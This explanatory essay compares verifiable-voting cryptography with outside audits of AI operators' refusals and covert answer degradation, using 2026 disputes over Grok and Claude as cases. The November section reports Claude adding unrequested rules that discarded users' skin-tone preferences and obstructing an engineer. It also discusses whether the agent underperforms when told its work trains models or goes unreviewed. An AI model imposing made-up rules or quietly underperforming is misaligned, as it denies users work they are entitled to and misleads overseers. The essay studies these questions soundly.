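# What End-to-End Verifiable Elections Teach about Auditing the Refusals of Deployed AI Models

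## What outsiders would have to verify about an AI operator's refusals

Most people who use a large AI model reach it through a company's app or API (an interface for programs). The operator is the company that runs the model, receives the requests and writes the log. Operators turn away some requests, such as those for help with malware or dangerous work in biology. In a refusal, the system declines a request and tells the user so. Customers, researchers and regulators may want to know how often the system refuses and whether the operator applies its rules as it describes them, but almost everything they can learn about either comes from the operator's own records.

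Similarly, in an election, an authority collects the ballots, counts them and announces the result, and a voter who distrusts it can do little after going home. The cryptographer David Chaum suggested in 1981 that cryptography could secure elections. Designs that took account of real polling places followed in 2004, according to *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016). They were meant to provide end-to-end verifiability, which is evidence that every vote passed unaltered from the voter's choice into the total, without requiring any trust in the authority's software. Whether refusals could be verified in a similar way depends on what happens to a request after it reaches the operator.

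### The path of one request

*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for adding safety checks to small language models, divides the path from request to answer into four stages. An input check admits or rejects the request, a second stage classifies it, a third retrieves supporting knowledge, and an output check releases or blocks the finished text. Each stage records its decision in a trace. The rules and thresholds are stored in a configuration separate from the model, so whoever deploys the system can change what gets through without retraining anything.

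Commercial services work in a broadly similar way. When a user asks Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 a question about toxicology, automated safety checks called classifiers examine it first. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that these checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and files, so material the user never typed can trigger them. If the classifiers flag the question, the service can pass it to the older Opus 5. Otherwise, Opus 5.5 starts writing its answer, and a classifier can still stop it partway through.

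OpenAI, which operates ChatGPT, describes a further check that can delay a response and can end in the notice "This content can't be shown". A run of risky-looking requests from one account may switch this check on for all of that account's requests, whatever their subject. Anthropic is also building "account trust signals" into its safeguards. Two people can therefore send the same words on the same day and get different results, even though the operator applies the same policy to both.

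Finally, outsiders would have to verify the log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API. These may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and are kept for up to 30 days unless the company has a legal or protective reason to keep them longer. Approved customers can have their content excluded. An auditor might therefore find no text to audit after two months, or even on the first day for those customers.

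The operator controls all of these steps. It sets the thresholds, picks the model, runs the output filter, writes the log, and fills in the field that tells a customer which model answered. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, saved that field for every call when they tested another Anthropic model, but treated it as a "best-effort signal" rather than a confirmed record of what had happened inside the operator's system. Users independently hold only a copy of what they sent and what they received.

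### What can come back

The plainest outcome is an answer from the model that the user chose.

Refusals are awkward to count because they take more than one form. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a classifier refusal as a successful response that carries the marker "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The model can also decline in its own words. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists those cases as ordinary text, but Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both kinds carry the marker. If *Handle streaming refusals* is right, a program that counts markers misses every refusal in the model's own words. Okonkwo and colleagues covered both possibilities by counting a response as a refusal if it had the marker or if its text matched a fixed list of phrases.

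A response may be partial because a classifier cuts the text off midway or because the model helps with only part of the request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and counts the first two as refusals in its yes-or-no analysis. The number of refusals therefore depends on where someone draws the line between refusal and compliance.

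With a fallback, a different and usually weaker model answers a refused request. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically and show a notice, but API customers have to switch it on. This difference can mislead a careful tester. Okonkwo and colleagues logged 1,945 refusals, found Fable 5 named as the model in all of them, and concluded that refused questions did not go to a fallback model as Anthropic had described. But they mention no fallback setting in their account of the method, and Bricken and colleagues state that a call without one returns a refusal, so the finding probably reflects how the test was configured. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's servers may also send its later requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour, although no model has declined those requests.

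Undisclosed degradation occurs when an operator deliberately weakens an answer without telling the user. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with limits of this kind on some AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then decided to make them visible.

Refusals should be distinct from errors, such as a server outage or a customer exceeding a usage limit, but the two can overlap. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes policy blocks that arrive as API errors with the code "cyber_policy", where Anthropic would send a successful response containing a refusal. Technical problems can also add to the number of refusals. If Anthropic's fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal back, so heavy traffic can increase refusals even when the requests and rules haven't changed.

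### Three things an operator may claim

The first kind of claim is that the model refused a particular request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and says "our model refused". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) could only attribute the refusal to OpenAI. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know that the request existed, that it came from this user and that the reply was a refusal. What else the account received would also matter, because OpenAI says the same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations.

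An operator may also claim that it refuses a share *r* of requests, where *r* is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests. Both numbers need a definition. At launch, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, according to the company's statement in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Suppose 100 sessions contain 40 requests each, and in 5 of them a classifier flags one request, the twenty-first. The same events give a rate of 5% by session but 0.125% by flagged request (5 in 4,000). If those five conversations stay on the weaker model from that request to the end, it serves 100 of the 4,000 requests, which gives a third rate of 2.5%.

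Changes in a rate pose the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% "in our testing", and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) relays a figure of roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Neither percentage shows what the rate was before the drop.

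Outsiders can count refusals only on requests they send themselves. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, 27.6% of 801 trials included at least one response from the fallback model, compared with the 20.9% Anthropic reports for the same benchmark. The test ran its agents in specially restricted environments, so the gap is not evidence that Anthropic miscounted. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5's refusal rates ranged from 8.0% on one set of medical questions to 99.4% on a set of rare-disease cases. These measurements are sound for the questions tested, but they are almost no help in estimating *r* for the traffic as a whole, because no outsider knows what that traffic contains.

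The most ambitious claim is that the operator handled every request under policy *P*. Bricken and colleagues made a claim of this kind when they wrote that "automated safety checks run on every request". One counterexample would refute such a claim, but no outsider sees every request, and *P* is hard to specify. It would have to include the model version, the classifiers and their thresholds, the account rules and the fallback routing in force at a given moment. Anthropic applies its default routing on its servers and does not publish it for each model. Even a correct refusal rate *r* would not show that the operator followed *P*, since an operator could refuse exactly 2% of requests but choose the wrong ones.

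### What a voter can check

*End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) explains verifiable voting to election officials by improving a public list in three steps. An example with five voters is enough to show the steps. Ruth, Omar and Lena vote yes on a proposal, and Tomas and Priya vote no.

In the first version, the authority posts each voter's name and vote on a bulletin board, a public list that everyone sees alike and to which entries can only be added. Omar can check his line, and anyone can count three votes in favor and two against. If the authority changes Omar's yes to a no, the proposal fails, but Omar can see why by checking the list. Because detection depends on voters checking, the list is good at exposing large-scale fraud but poor at exposing a single altered vote. If each voter independently checks with a probability of 5%, one altered vote has a 5%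 chance of being detected, while the chance of detecting at least one of 100 altered votes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

The first list also shows the whole town how Omar voted, which makes it easier to bribe or threaten voters (the danger that coercion-resistant systems address). So the authority posts a pseudonym for each voter instead of a name. It can then cheat by giving Ruth and Lena, who both voted yes, the same pseudonym, 17, and posting "17: yes" once. That leaves room for a fifth line, where the authority adds an invented no vote. The board shows five votes and every voter's check succeeds, but the proposal loses by two votes to three. An AI operator that issues its own request numbers could do something similar with two users who send the same question.

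In the third version each vote goes onto the board next to the voter's real name, but encrypted, with some randomness mixed in so that two yes votes look different. Omar can no longer read his own line, and one check becomes three:

- Cast as intended: Omar can get convincing evidence that his encrypted vote contains the yes he chose. Many systems provide it through a challenge, a test in which the machine commits to its output before learning whether it is being tested.
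- Recorded as cast: Omar can find exactly that encrypted vote on the public list.
- Tallied as recorded: anyone can check that the result includes all the listed votes correctly, without learning how any one person voted.

There are two common ways to do the last of these. The authority can shuffle the encrypted votes before opening them and prove that it changed none. Or it can use encryption that allows votes to be added while still encrypted. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the five encrypted votes combine into an encryption of 3. The authority then opens only that sum and proves that it did so honestly.

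Ali and Murray also use a second set of terms, which sorts the checks by who can carry them out. Individual verifiability means that a voter can confirm that her own vote is in the set of cast votes, and in most systems the first two checks provide this. Universal verifiability means that any observer can confirm the tally. Eligibility verifiability means that an observer can confirm that an eligible voter cast each vote. This guards against stuffing, which is adding entries that no real person caused. If the authority adds "Viktor: no" to the first list, all five voters still find their own entries correct, and only a comparison with the register of voters reveals the false one.

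All these checks reflect a more general requirement called software independence. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) adopts Ronald Rivest and John Wack's definition, under which a voting system is software independent if an unnoticed change or fault in its software cannot undetectably alter the outcome. It is strongly software independent if the authority can also correct the outcome without holding the election again. A touchscreen machine with no paper trail is not software independent, but paper ballots can be, given good evidence that the pile is complete and a check such as a risk-limiting audit, which compares a random sample with the reported result. An operator's refusal statistics usually have the same weakness as the touchscreen machine. If a fault in the logging code dropped all partial refusals, the published rate would fall, and there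 would be no other record to check it against.

### Four tools

Most of the systems that try to meet these requirements use the same few pieces of cryptography.

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, even the smallest change gives a different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same string. Anthropic's servers remember which conversations have fallen back by storing a hash and the name of the model, but not the messages.

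A hash alone does not hide a short message well, since anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and compare the results. To make a commitment, the sender therefore hashes the message *m* together with a long random number *s* and publishes the result, *c* = H(*m*, *s*). Readers cannot work out *m* from *c*, but when the sender later reveals *m* and *s*, they can recompute the hash to check that the message has not changed.

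To create digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check that a message came from the signer and has not changed since. A receipt is a signed statement, held by the voter or user, that a particular ballot or request was accepted. Benaloh and colleagues point out that a machine rigged to discard certain votes can print invalid signatures on the receipts for those votes, so voters need a way to test the signature before they leave.

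In an append-only log, each new entry includes a hash of what came before. If the operator later edits or deletes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match, and anyone who saved one of those hashes before the change can prove that the log was altered. The hashes can't expose a request that the operator handled but never logged.

Everyone knows that an election result comes from adding up the votes. None of these tools supplies a similarly public rule for refusals, which depend on a combination of classifiers, model and account history that the operator keeps largely secret. Allowing for this difference, the voting guarantees become the following questions.

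| Guarantee | In the five-voter election | For requests to an AI operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | Does Omar's encrypted vote contain his yes? | Does the log entry correctly state what the user asked and what came back, including any fallback or undisclosed degradation? |
| Recorded as cast | Is that same vote on the public list? | Is the entry in a log that everyone sees alike, and can the user prove it if the entry is missing? |
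| Tallied as recorded | Do the listed votes add up to three against two? | Can anyone recompute the refusal rate from the entries, under a stated rule for partial answers, fallbacks and errors? |
| Individual verifiability | Can Omar check his own vote? | Can a user check the entry for their own request without exposing what they asked? |
| Universal verifiability | Can a stranger check the count? | Can someone who sent no requests check a claim about all of them? |
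| Eligibility verifiability | Did a registered voter cast each vote? | Did a real user cause each entry, or did the operator add harmless requests to lower the rate? |
| Software independence | Would a fault that changed the result leave a trace? | If the filter or the logging code failed, or changed overnight, would anything outside the operator's control show it? |

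## Two disputes of 2026: Grok's image refusals and Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

In January 2026 the social network X announced restrictions on image editing by its chatbot, Grok, but people soon found that Grok still made edits it should have refused. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits that weakened some of its answers without any sign to the user, so the model appeared to comply when it was holding back. Outsiders learned far more about Grok's failures than about Fable 5's limits, mainly because Grok's output was published.

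### How outsiders counted Grok's images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which has an account on Musk's platform X. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could have Grok remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. They flooded its account with such requests, some involving photos of children, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* mentions a selfie that a schoolgirl took before school, which Grok altered to show her in a bikini.

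Grok posted its images publicly on X, so people outside the company could count them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted in eleven days. It sorted them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualized images, or 65% of the sample, which scales up to 3,002,712 of the images posted. The CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of these sexualized images showed children.

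The New York Times separately estimated from X data that there were at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. This is compatible with the CCDH's larger number, which also included men and children and covered two more days.

With a sample of 20,000, the 95% margin of error on the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images. The estimate for children is much rougher because 23,000 out of 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, which gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Labeling errors could matter more than sampling error. If one in twenty of the images labeled as sexualized were mislabeled, the total would drop by about 150,000, five times the sampling margin.

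Several news reports describe the 4.6 million images as everything Grok generated in the period, but MLex describes them as what Grok posted publicly on X. If MLex is right, the estimate leaves out any images people made privately, and Grok's full output was larger.

Neither estimate shows how often Grok refused requests. The 65% is a share of images, and a refused request produces no image. If each accepted request led to one image, Grok would have posted the same three million sexualized images whether it had received three million requests for them and refused none, or received 30 million and refused 90%. Those would be very different safeguards, but an auditor could not distinguish them even with a perfect count of the images.

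### What testers found after each restriction

X said on January 9 that only paying users could now edit images. But according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), people without a subscription could still edit photos and digitally undress the people in them. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting and shameful, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok. On January 14, X added technical restrictions on edits that undress people, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people.

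A single counterexample from a free account was enough to refute the first announcement, and anyone could look for one without access to xAI's records. The evidence about the app is harder to interpret because the rule of January 14 may have covered only X. If so, the app broke no rule, even though its users could get the same pictures.

A counterexample also does not show how often the new restrictions worked. Only the operator received all the attempts, so outsiders could not tell whether the restrictions had stopped 99% of them or 10%. A later proposal for a standard refusal record cites the Grok incident as motivation.

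### The paragraph in Anthropic's system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that one paragraph in the card angered researchers and developers within hours.

The software developer Willison (2026) copied the paragraph onto a blog the next day. In that paragraph, Anthropic announced limits on requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or specialized AI chips. When Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the user would see the request fall back to another model. For requests about frontier AI development, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, and the safeguards would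 "not be visible to the user".

The paragraph listed three possible methods. In prompt modification, the operator's software changes the text before the model reads it. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra or selected parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. With all three, the output is still ordinary text, and the response could still list Fable 5 as the model without being strictly false. A customer who saved every response and checked every field would find nothing unusual.

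On the day it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic forecast that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Together, these figures imply a large effect on a few customers. If the affected organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect around 30% of it (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, the share would be around 3%.

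### Why Anthropic hid the limits

Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. Its *System Card* (2026) says the company restricted the work to avoid speeding up other developers who might build similarly risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that danger was. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and technical safeguards were meant to stop the people most willing to break that rule. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, adds that Anthropic later named foreign adversaries as the primary target.

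The reasons for secrecy came out two days after the launch, in a statement that Willison also copied. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic ship the model quickly with very few false positives.

Hiding the limits has a real advantage, because someone who gets a refusal can reword the request until it goes through, while someone who gets a mediocre answer may never realize there is a limit to get around. But it also keeps the same information from honest users and auditors. And since the card had announced the limits publicly, people working on AI now had a reason to distrust any poor answer in their field, including the great majority that Anthropic's limits had not affected.

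Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Will Brown, research lead at the startup Prime Intellect, said in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that developers would not know whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, because the company would not tell them. Brown also pointed to outside firms that test frontier models for safety and reliability. If such a firm had measured Fable 5's skill at AI engineering, it might have published a low score as the model's true ability.

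In the reactions that Goldman collected, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared for medical research that depends on AI. The revised card partly addresses Neyshabur's concern by stating that the classifiers narrowly target frontier model development and should not affect most AI research.

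Making the limits visible would address most of Brown's objections but not Howard's, because a lab that openly withholds its best model from rivals gains the same advantage as one that does so secretly.

### What the reversal changed

Anthropic told Fortune on June 10 that it would make the safeguards visible, and apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff". It would now handle flagged requests the way it handles those in biology and cybersecurity, by refusing openly or falling back to an older model, Opus 4.8. The restriction stayed in place, which disappointed Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop it.

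The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so the change probably raised the number of refusals. Under the original policy, a thousand deliberately weakened answers would have added nothing to Fable 5's refusal rate. Under the new one, the same requests would all produce refusals or fallbacks. Someone who followed only the refusal rate would have thought Anthropic had become stricter that week, even though it had become more open.

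Anthropic revised the card on June 11 and removed the disputed paragraph, whose wording survives in outside copies such as Willison's. Anthropic listed the changes in a changelog, but the card's cover still carries the date June 9. The revised card keeps a short account of the first safeguards, which modified Claude's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, the version of the model for vetted partners. Anthropic reports that it was tracking signs of distress in the model at the time, and that the launched version of the safeguards caused no increase in them.

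### The sabotage complaints of November

The distrust returned five months later with a new model. Anthropic's launch post of November 9, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), disclosed that the company had limited the model's progress during training in skills that could most directly speed up AI development (quoted in Breunig's *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, 2026). In areas such as optimizing kernels (the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips), the model performed at about the level of the cheaper Opus 5.5.

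On November 24, Pietro Schirano, a developer and former Anthropic contractor, posted on X that Claude models try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". He had written an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that sent such work to OpenAI and Google models instead. The post drew nearly three million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026).

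A developer who posts as Astropulse then compared two image models, one built with Claude and trained for 24,000 steps, the other built with Google's Gemini Neon and trained for only 4,000. Astropulse also had Gemini Neon audit other projects, and reported that removing Claude's changes made a model run 1.6 times faster. That is decent evidence that the code was slow, but incompetence can make code slow without any hidden limit. The comparison of image models also involved only one pair of training runs.

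Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, had more specific evidence. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) describes an audit, also run with Gemini Neon, which found that Claude had added rules treating skin tone as a protected field. Kozloski published a test in which a member marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important" and the software discarded the whole entry, including the eye color. By Keeper's count, this had happened to about 6.5% of the members who had written preferences about looks.

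Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He told Schirano that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time", as Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. Arbus acknowledged the training limits on Fable 5.2 and called the hidden limits of June, which had lasted two days, a mistake. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's coverage, he attributed some of the behavior to overcaution, in which Claude holds too firmly to rules it made up during a long task, and said this also occurred in models without the new training limits.

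The same bad code could therefore have at least three causes. Anthropic's servers might have weakened the answer after detecting its topic, as they did in June. The model might lack a skill because of how Anthropic trained it. The model might also have made an ordinary mistake or followed a misguided rule of its own. Arbus denied only the first, and the launch post had already disclosed a case of the second.

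Keeper's case fits the third explanation best. Its software has little to do with frontier AI development, and the company's logs, as 凤凰网 describes them, show Claude repeatedly obstructing an engineer who wanted to let users match by race and skin color. If overcaution was the cause, Anthropic did not deliberately weaken anything, so even a complete record of its interventions would not include this case, although Keeper's customers would still have lost their preferences.

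Some complainants relied on Claude's admissions. Breunig argues these are worthless as evidence, because a model will almost always apologize at the end of a long, frustrating session, even if it made the right choice.

*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) compared how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handled the same programming tasks under three descriptions. The first gave only the task, the second added that the code would become training data for a new model, and the third also stated that no human would review it. In the initial experiment on kernels, costs rose by 42% to 62% and quality fell by 25%. In a larger rerun, the difference in quality shrank and became statistically inconclusive, although the cost increase replicated better. On a second task, fixing a bug in the training of a small language model, every run found the same fix, and the agent's average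 number of turns rose from 4.8 to 5.7.

This is weak evidence against dramatic sabotage triggered by how the user describes the work, at least on those tasks. It can't settle Schirano's complaint, because all three descriptions would have produced equally weakened code if Anthropic had lowered Claude's skill at writing kernels for everyone, or if its servers had detected the kernel task itself and intervened each time.

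### Which claims outsiders could check

| Dispute | Claim at issue | What outsiders established alone | What only the operator's records could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, January | Only paying users can edit images, and Grok no longer undresses people | Roughly three million sexualized images in eleven days, and edits that still worked after the restrictions | How many requests Grok refused, and what share of attempts succeeded after each restriction |
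| Fable 5, June | Hidden limits affect about 0.03% of traffic | Nothing beyond the text that Anthropic had published | Which requests and customers the limits affected, how much weaker the answers were, and when the limits ended |
| Claude's code, November | Anthropic does not weaken answers about AI research at serving time | Some of the code was slow or discarded users' preferences | Whether the servers altered the prompt or the model in those sessions |

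One exception would refute either X's claim in January or Anthropic's in November. With Grok, a tester could recognize an exception immediately, since a free account either produced an edited photo or did not. An answer that Anthropic had secretly weakened would look like any other poor answer, so a user could receive one without knowing it. A log of refusals would not help that user, because the system never refused. The log would have to record how the servers had changed the prompt or the model for each request, and the user would need a reason to trust the record.

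## Helios: challenging a voting machine, and sending test requests to an AI system

Voters have a similar problem with a machine that encrypts their votes. An encrypted yes looks no different from an encrypted no, so a rigged machine could swap them without the voter noticing. In 2006 the cryptographer Josh Benaloh introduced a way for voters to test the machine during the election. Ali and Murray call it voter-initiated auditing, and others call it the Benaloh challenge. Helios, a web-based voting system that Ben Adida presented in 2008, uses it, as does ElectionGuard, an open-source kit for building verifiable voting systems.

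### How a voter challenges the machine

Suppose Omar votes yes in Helios. The voting software in his browser picks a random number *r*, encrypts his vote together with *r*, and shows him a hash of the result. The hash commits the software to this encrypted vote. The software shows the hash before it asks Omar whether he wants to cast the vote or challenge it.

If Omar casts the encrypted vote, *r* stays secret. If he challenges it, the software must reveal *r*. He can then use a separate program to encrypt a yes with the same *r* and compare the result with the encrypted vote that the software committed to. If the software had encrypted a no, the two would not match, whatever number it revealed, because each encrypted vote decrypts to only one choice.

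Helios discards a challenged ballot, and Omar fills in a new one, which he can again cast or challenge. Anyone who knows *r* can prove what the ballot contains, so Omar could sell his vote if Helios let him cast a ballot he had challenged. He can choose any candidate on the ballots he challenges, so they reveal nothing about his real vote. ElectionGuard gives the voter a confirmation code, also a hash of the encrypted ballot, before the voter decides whether to cast or challenge the ballot. After voting ends, the election's trustees decrypt and publish the challenged ballots.

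Omar therefore never tests the ballot he casts. In *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second Device*, Müller and Truderung (2023) prefer methods that check the cast ballot itself. In Estonia's internet elections, voters can scan a code with their phone, which fetches their submitted ballot and displays the vote. This is easier to understand, but the phone learns how they voted. The code also contains the random number, which a voter could show to a vote buyer as proof of their vote.

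A failed challenge can also end in a dispute. If the opened ballot contains a no, Omar knows that he chose yes, but the authority can reply that he pressed the wrong button. *vVote* (2014) describes a system for elections in the Australian state of Victoria that used a different test. It says that filling in a ballot with 30 candidates more than once would take too long, and that the guarantee would depend on voters following "quite a subtle randomised protocol". Voters could instead test a blank ballot form before filling it in, so the test didn't rely on their account of how they had voted.

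### The chance of catching a rigged machine

Let *c* be the share of ballots that voters challenge, and suppose the machine alters *k* ballots. Each altered ballot escapes a challenge with probability 1 − *c*. If the challenges are independent of each other and of the alterations, all *k* escape with probability (1 − *c*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ.

If voters challenge 2% of ballots and the machine alters 100, the chance that at least one challenge catches it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance is about 18% if the machine alters only 10 ballots, and it reaches 95% at 149. The method therefore protects a national election, where an attacker may need to change thousands of votes, much better than a close local one. If a machine altered every ballot, an average of 49 altered ballots would be cast before a challenge caught it. Each switched vote moves the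 margin by two, so 49 could overturn a lead of 90.

The independence assumption matters because a rigged system can single out voters who are unlikely to challenge, as *OpenVoting* (2019) points out. Suppose that half the voters challenge 4% of their ballots and the other half never challenge. The average challenge rate is still 2%, but if a machine alters only the second group's ballots, challenges can't catch it, however many it alters. The attacker doesn't need to identify individuals. Even when officials hand out preprinted ballots at random, an attacker may be able to guess how the people at one polling station will vote, and that few of them will challenge.

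Predictable habits also help the attacker. *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* (2023) treats the challenge as a game in which the voter chooses the round in which to cast the ballot, and the machine chooses the round in which to cheat. If the voter casts before the machine cheats, the vote is safe. If both choose the same round, the machine alters the vote undetected. If the voter is still challenging when the machine cheats, the voter catches it. A voter who always challenges once and then casts will lose to a machine that encrypts the first ballot honestly and alters the second. A voter who tosses a coin each round to decide whether to challenge or cast has an even chance of catching the machine whenever it cheats, and needs one extra ballot on average.

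*RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021), which describes designs for voting by mail, leaves the choice to a public lottery. In RemoteVote, the authority publishes encrypted ballots in pairs, and after voters receive their paper ballots, a public random draw determines which half of each pair the authority must open. A forged encryption has a 50% chance of being opened, and voters who don't care about the process can ignore it and vote as usual. But a forgery is caught only if someone compares the opened half with the paper ballot. If 4% of voters do so, the chance of catching a forgery is about 2%, the same as before.

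### How many voters check

Real voters seem to check rarely, and often miss errors when they do. Müller and Truderung judge the Benaloh challenge ineffective in practice, citing two usability studies that concluded voters tend not to verify their votes and have serious trouble understanding this kind of audit.

*U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems* (Haney, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly more hopeful picture. In laboratory experiments with early polling-place systems, people had difficulty casting votes, were confused about the purpose of the technology and were unlikely to verify. But verifiable systems have also been used in four small American elections. Three of these used ElectionGuard, in Fulton, Wisconsin (2020), Preston, Idaho (2022) and College Park, Maryland (2023). In exit interviews, voters reported few difficulties and liked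 being able to confirm that their votes had counted. The interviews did not cover what happened when voters checked their ballots after leaving, and people may appreciate a check without using it.

The clearest numbers come from studies of a simpler task, noticing that a machine has changed a vote. For her 2007 dissertation on electronic voting machines, Sarah Everett altered votes on the final review screen, and more than 60% of participants did not notice. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) describes a mock polling place where 241 participants used machines that changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. Spoken reminders from poll workers helped, but a sign did not.

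These participants were shown the altered vote in plain text, whereas a Benaloh challenge requires more effort and understanding. The *c* in the formula must therefore be the share of ballots that voters challenge, check correctly and would report if the check failed. If voters challenge 2% of ballots but only half of those voters recognize and report a failed check, the chance of catching at least one of 100 altered ballots falls from 87% to 63%.

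### Challenging an AI operator

Auditors of an AI service would at least not have to rely on the patience of ordinary users. A research group could write a program that sends thousands of test requests and checks every reply. To work like a Benaloh challenge, the procedure would need four steps:

1. The auditor writes a request, notes the outcome that the operator's published policy calls for, and commits to both by depositing a hash with a third party.
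2. The auditor sends the request through an ordinary account.
3. The operator sends its reply together with a signed commitment to the log entry. The entry states the request, the outcome, the model version and any change the servers made to the prompt or the model.
4. The auditor reveals that the request was a test, and the operator opens the commitment.

The auditor can then compare the log entry with the reply, and the reply with the expected outcome. Other users' commitments stay unopened, so the audit doesn't expose what they asked.

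If the operator had logged a refusal as a normal answer, the opened entry would contradict the reply that the auditor saved. The detection formula applies here too, but the number of tests is more useful than the share of traffic tested, since even a large audit would cover only a tiny part of the traffic. Suppose the operator writes false entries for 0.03% of requests, the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Fable 5 to affect. A thousand tests that resemble ordinary traffic would have a 26% chance of finding at least one false entry, and 10,000 would have a 95% chance. If the false entries all concerned one subject, such as AI development, tests on that subject would find them much sooner.

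This procedure would not catch everything that a Benaloh challenge catches. When Omar's software reveals *r*, his checking program can repeat the encryption and check that the result is identical. An auditor can't repeat the operator's calculation without the model, its settings and the filters around it. If the operator logs "no changes to prompt or model" and the reply is mediocre, the auditor has nothing to compare the reply with. Tests can therefore expose a false entry about a visible refusal, but not necessarily one about undisclosed degradation. Detecting such degradation would take evidence of which software handled the request.

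### Requests with no clear right answer

Omar knows whether he chose yes or no, but an auditor often can't be sure whether a policy calls for a refusal. The policy may allow general questions about toxicology and forbid instructions for making a weapon, but many requests fall in between, and the right response may depend on who is asking and what they asked before. If the system refuses such a request, the auditor can't simply report an error.

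Even deciding whether a reply is a refusal can be difficult. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, reviewed 110 of ChatGPT's responses by hand and found three that stated a refusal but still supplied code. Two other models also judged whether each response gave substantive help. GPT-5 disagreed with the human reviewer on 17 responses when its instructions did not say how to treat a refusal followed by help, but on only 8 when one added sentence said to count it as help.

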